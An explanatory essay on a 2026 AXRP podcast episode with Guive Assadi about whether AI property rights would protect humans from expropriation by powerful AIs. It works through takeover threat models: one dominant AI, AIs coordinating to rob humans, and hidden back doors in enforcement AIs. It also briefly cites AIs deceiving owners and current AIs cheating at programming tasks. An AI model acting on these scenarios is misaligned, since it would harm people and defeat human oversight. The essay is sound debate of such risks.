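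Daniel Filan questioned Assadi about this in February 2026 in *48 - Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an episode of the AXRP podcast. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells leading AI laboratories training environments where AI models practise tasks. Mechanize therefore has a commercial interest in the development of more capable AI.

Assadi's main example is Alaska, where everything outside federal ownership is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would easily win a war against them. Assadi thinks they refrain partly because they care about Alaskans, but mostly because the seizure would destroy everyone else's trust in property. He also cites Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation and requisitioned peasants' crops. Industrial output fell by 80%,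 and the grain harvest by 40%. (Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the seizures may not explain the whole collapse.)

The argument requires that seizing human property would lose powerful AIs more in future business than the property is worth. Suppose a group of powerful AIs earns 10 a year from its dealings with weaker ones, starting next year. With a discount factor of 0.95, these dealings are worth 190 today. The group could also seize human property worth 20 at no direct cost. If the weaker AIs responded by withdrawing a tenth of their business, the group would lose 19, so it would still seize the property. If they withdrew a fifth, it would lose 38, so it would hold back. A smaller response would be enough to protect people who owned less. If their property were worth only 2, the threat of losing slightly more than 1% of the business would deter the group.

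The Yukos affair suggests that owners learn from what happens to others, since the attacks on Yukos also hurt the shares of other Russian companies. But the state took Yukos's oilfields anyway. Other owners' alarm protects a victim only if the taker loses more from it than the property is worth.

### A country to retire to

In *Prefer Law to Values*, the economist Robin Hanson (2009) compares living among robots far more capable than humans to retiring in a foreign country. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they care less about whether local employers want them, but they still want low prices and protection from theft. They have little reason to care about the local people's values, provided those people obey the law. Hanson thinks humans should judge robots the same way. If robots kept the peace with humans using the same law they used among themselves, people's "retirement income" could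 buy them a comfortable, though perhaps not central, place in the robots' world.

A country that robbed its foreign retirees would probably attract fewer new ones, so it has much the same reason for restraint as a company that needs outside capital. Robots that no longer needed human money would not have this reason. Hanson's analogy therefore depends on the robots applying the same law to everyone.

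Assadi gives a reason AIs might respect human property. He expects AIs to surpass people at different tasks at different times, so the two would work together under human property law for a long period. By the time AIs no longer needed people, they would have savings and contracts that depended on this law. For that to happen, governments would have to let AIs own property while people still had the power to decide whether to.

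### Could AIs draw the line at usefulness?

Filan objects that property rights are valuable because they help productive people coordinate and give them a reason to invest. Alaskans work, could put up some resistance, and are in much the same position as other Americans, whereas people who produced nothing would be in a very different position from working AIs. The AIs could choose to take property only from those who did no useful work, so a working AI would seem to have no reason to fear losing its own.

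Assadi replies that AIs that are useful today can expect to become obsolete. He imagines three kinds of AI, called A, B and C in order of ability. The A AIs have jobs now, but better systems will eventually replace them, leaving them in the same position as humans, with savings and no work. A rule that takes property from those who aren't useful therefore threatens everyone who will one day stop being useful.

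The fear of losing its property once it is obsolete could affect an AI's decisions long before then. Suppose an AI can pay 100 for a machine that earns 8 a year. If the AI has a discount factor of 0.95 and can keep the machine forever, these earnings are worth 152 today. If it has a 10% chance each year of becoming obsolete and losing the machine, they are worth only 47, so it will not buy. The purchase would make sense only if the AI expected to remain useful for about 40 more years.

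If AIs could keep upgrading themselves, they might never become obsolete, which could remove the fear. Assadi asks why people could not be upgraded too. Filan answers that developers can record an AI's training data, inspect its artificial neurons and design it to be easy to upgrade, whereas human brains did not evolve to be easy to upgrade. Assadi points out that a digital copy of a human brain would share some of these advantages, and that upgrading people may be worthwhile even if it costs much more. But if AIs could stay useful and people could not, a rule that let others take property from owners who are no longer useful would harm only people, so the AIs would have no reason to oppose it.

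Filan also suggests that AI progress might eventually end because nobody could get any more out of each atom of matter. Assadi thinks changing fashions could make particular AIs obsolete even then. If they didn't, and everyone knew which generation of AIs would be the last, restraint could unravel as it does before a company's last share sale. The last generation would have no successors to fear, and the unraveling would spread back through earlier generations to the AIs that decide what happens to humans.

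Assadi also suggests that AIs that will never become obsolete may still need weaker AIs to work for them. If they robbed humans, the weaker AIs might go on strike or demand higher wages. Filan imagines the strongest AIs doing 60% of the work and weaker ones doing the rest. In that case, the strongest could kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Assadi replies that the weaker AIs could destroy their computers first. An economy might also always need small, cheap AIs for simple tasks, so the strongest would have to replace the ones they had killed. Filan and Assadi agree that it is an open question whether owners would make such valuable computers too hard to destroy.

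It is also uncertain whether AIs would treat humans well to set an example for their successors. Filan points out that people could spare pigs so that future AIs would learn to spare people, but they generally don't. Assadi replies that animals don't follow a rule against killing, so people who eat them aren't breaking a shared one. Also, most people have never thought about how future AIs might treat them, while AIs will know that better AIs are coming. Assadi says the argument may give him a reason to become a vegetarian again. But Filan estimates that most people who work on AI risk eat meat, although they have thought about powerful AIs more than almost anyone.

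### When other AIs would not be alarmed

Assadi describes three situations in which the existing property system might not protect people:

| Situation | Why taking human property would cost little trust |
|---|---|
| One AI dominates | It does not need any other AI's trust |
| AIs coordinate almost perfectly | They can agree to rob humans and trust each other to stop there |
| Only AIs may own property, and they expect this rule to last | They infer that their own property is safe |

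In the earlier calculation, each of these would mean that other AIs withdrew almost no business. The powerful AIs would then take human property even if it was worth very little.

A single AI might come to dominate if AI systems improved their own software faster and faster. Assadi discusses a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth in which r is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and fizzles out if it is below 1. Assadi thought r had perhaps a 50% chance of being above 1 in recent years, but expected it to be lower if the supply of chips and outside data stopped growing. He put the chance of a software explosion at 5% to 10%, but called the estimates of r extremely noisy.

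On the podcast, Assadi also estimated the risk of an outcome such as human extinction or slavery at 5% to 10% if AIs had property rights, and perhaps twice that if they did not. He attributed much of the remaining risk to a single AI, or a well-coordinated society of AIs, rapidly outgrowing the rest of the world economy and no longer depending on it.

AIs that coordinated perfectly would not need property rights to avoid conflict with each other. Assadi thinks AIs will coordinate better than people, but not perfectly. Even rational parties can fail to agree if they cannot reveal their strength without weakening their position, or cannot bind themselves to keep a promise. AIs might share their code to prove their intentions, but neural networks are hard to interpret, even for the AIs themselves. They might jointly design a "treaty bot", an AI that enforces an agreement, but one party could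 hide a back door in it, and a weaker party might be unable to check for one.

However, powerful AIs could rob humans without perfect coordination if they convinced enough of the weaker AIs that the robbery would stop there. In the earlier example, if a promise led weaker AIs to withdraw 5% of business instead of 20%, the powerful AIs would lose 9.5 and gain 20. The effect would be similar if AIs could inspect each other's goals directly, because they would have less need to rely on reputation.

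Filan suggests that AIs could coordinate in ways people cannot understand, just as ants cannot understand a contract. Assadi replies that people don't trade with ants because ants cannot understand an offer, while humans can. Someone who sells ice cream on a beach does not understand Amazon's corporate structure either, but Amazon does not steal the ice cream. This is a fair answer to the claim that different abilities always lead to theft. But a state can punish both Amazon and the ice cream seller, so Amazon's restraint is poor evidence of what it would do without a state.

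The rule that only AIs may own property may be the hardest of these alternatives to dismiss, because it requires neither a single ruler nor perfect coordination. Assadi asks why AIs would divide the world into AIs and humans when they could form many other coalitions, including some with humans. He thinks denying AIs rights would make this division more likely, and cites slave revolts that ended in massacres of free people.

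Zvi Mowshowitz gives a different forecast in *Dos Capital* (2026), a reply to several writers, including Assadi. He predicts that if AIs could own property, they would end up with nearly all the capital even if people kept their legal rights. If people did not lose their wealth quickly enough, he would expect the AIs to coordinate to take it while respecting each other's property. Groups with a lot of wealth and little power have often been expropriated.

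Assadi accepts that AIs will eventually own most property, but thinks this makes a war over the rest less likely. The earlier calculation partly supports him, because a smaller prize is easier to protect, but only if other AIs would see a robbery of humans as a threat to themselves.

### What conquerors left to the conquered

Assadi argues that total expropriation has been rarer in history than people think. The Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility after the conquest of Mexico, and some Indian princes kept their lands throughout British rule. The Mongols considered killing the population of northern China and turning the land into pasture, but an adviser persuaded them to tax the Chinese instead.

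These examples only weakly support Assadi's argument, which is meant to cover people who have nothing to tax and no help to offer. The conquered people were still useful. The Mongols wanted taxes, and Assadi himself says the Spanish kept the Aztec royals to make Mexico easier to govern. Both conquerors behaved like Olson's stationary bandit.

The treatment of the Cherokee is a harder case. Under President Jefferson, the United States encouraged them to adopt modern farming, which would let them live on much less land. President Jackson later broke the government's agreements with them, and the government forced them to move to what is now Oklahoma. Assadi argues that this was irrational as well as unjust, because tribes further west learned not to trust the United States and fought harder.

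The other tribes took the Cherokee removal as a sign that they would be next, which is the inference Assadi's argument depends on. But many white Americans did not. Settlers had been moving onto Cherokee land before the government acted. Citizens were in a position similar to that of AIs under a rule that only AIs may own property.

Filan worries that one such breach could start a chain reaction. Even if robbing people were never quite worthwhile, each AI might have a 0.5% chance of doing it. With 200 AIs acting independently, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did, and the others would then have less reason to hold back. Assadi agrees that this is somewhat concerning, but suggests that AIs might police each other to protect the system. He says the United States should have done this by stopping the settlers.

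Assadi considers Tasmania the clearest case where total expropriation may have benefited those who carried it out. Rising seas had cut its inhabitants off from Australia about 12,000 years earlier, and the small population had lost many of its technologies. They had no central authority the British could negotiate with. Settlers killed many of them, and the British sent most of the survivors to a penal colony, where they gradually died. Assadi thinks the case of AIs and humans will be different because the gap between them will start small and they will share a system of property from the beginning. Filan notes that the gap will presumably become just as large in the end, so humans would have to rely mainly on the shared system for protection.

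### Taking a little at a time

AIs could also take only part of what people own. Assadi considers Jefferson's policy of buying the tribes' land economically rational, although the sales were partly coerced and might have left the tribes with about a tenth of their land. Filan asks whether people should therefore expect a war in which they lose, say, 10% of their property. Assadi thinks this is much more likely if AIs have no property rights. If AIs do have these rights, he expects them to become rich through wages and investment and have no reason to fight. He still expects wars and revolutions to continue, and some people to lose their property in them.

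Small seizures may be harder to deter than large ones. In the earlier example, the powerful AIs would gain 2 by taking a tenth of human property, so the seizure would be profitable unless weaker AIs withdrew more than about 1% of their business. If each seizure was too small to alarm the weaker AIs, the powerful AIs could repeat it, and after ten seizures of a tenth of what remained, people would have about 35% of what they had owned.

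A seizure might also look like an ordinary tax. Governments tax property every year, and people don't generally conclude that the rest will soon be taken. AIs that controlled a government could heavily tax the kinds of property owned mostly by humans, and other AIs might see no threat to themselves.

### Does everything depend on the AI's goals?

Simon Lermen, in *On Owning Galaxies* (2026), rejects the idea that people's shares in AI companies will one day buy them moons or galaxies. He argues that property rights depend on power, and that a superintelligent AI would have much more power than any court or state. In his view, a chief executive with an obedient superintelligence would not resign just because the board had a legal right to dismiss him, and a disobedient superintelligence would ignore a document saying that the board controlled it. Even an AI that nominally respected property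 could trick people into signing theirs away, which would resemble tunneling through a deal that looks legal.

Lermen accepts that AIs might respect each other's property because war would often leave them worse off. But he sees no reason why their agreements would include humans, and compares this to how humans don't respect the territory that dogs mark on trees.

A commenter on *On Owning Galaxies* answers with a model by the biologist John Maynard Smith, in which animals do better by respecting the claim of whoever arrived first than by always fighting or always giving way. Suppose two AIs want something worth 10, and losing a fight does 30 in damage. If they are equally strong and always fight, each loses 10 on average. If the AI that arrived first always keeps the prize, and each is first half the time, each gains 5 on average. An AI that always fought while the others followed this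 rule would average zero.

But this works only because fights are costly. An AI that took everything from a human who could do no damage would average 10. The commenter suggests that robbing weak owners would undermine the rule between AIs of similar strength. This is Assadi's argument again, and it has the same weakness, because a rule that protects whichever AI took possession first, but no humans, would prevent fights between AIs just as well.

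If AIs can trust each other without protecting humans, people have to rely on what AIs want. Assadi thinks property rights could influence what AIs want too. If AIs could keep their wages, companies could recover the cost of training them only by making AIs that wanted to pay some of those wages back. This would reward companies for giving AIs the right goals. Filan objects that a company able to do this could probably make its AIs do whatever else it wanted, so people would have less need for the protection of property rights. Assadi replies that later AIs may gradually acquire different goals, and people would then need that protection. He also suggests letting companies keep a fixed share of their AIs' earnings, which would not depend on the AIs' generosity.

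The writer Scott Alexander, replying to Lermen, agrees that nobody will keep anything if AIs have the wrong goals. But he argues that property could survive if developers succeed in making AIs follow their written specifications. Those specifications would probably tell AIs to obey the law and defer to some kind of corporate board. Rich and powerful people would want to preserve the existing order, and the change might happen too fast for anyone else to overthrow it.

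Other commenters are less confident. One points out that current AIs cheat at programming tasks, so they have not fully absorbed their developers' instructions. Another thinks a chief executive could secretly redirect an AI to serve himself. Alexander considers this difficult because the executive would need the help of employees who might resign or alert the government. A further reply is that a whole company might more easily direct an AI against everyone else. Outsiders would then depend on the restraint of the people controlling the AI, even if the AI would not expropriate anyone on its own initiative.
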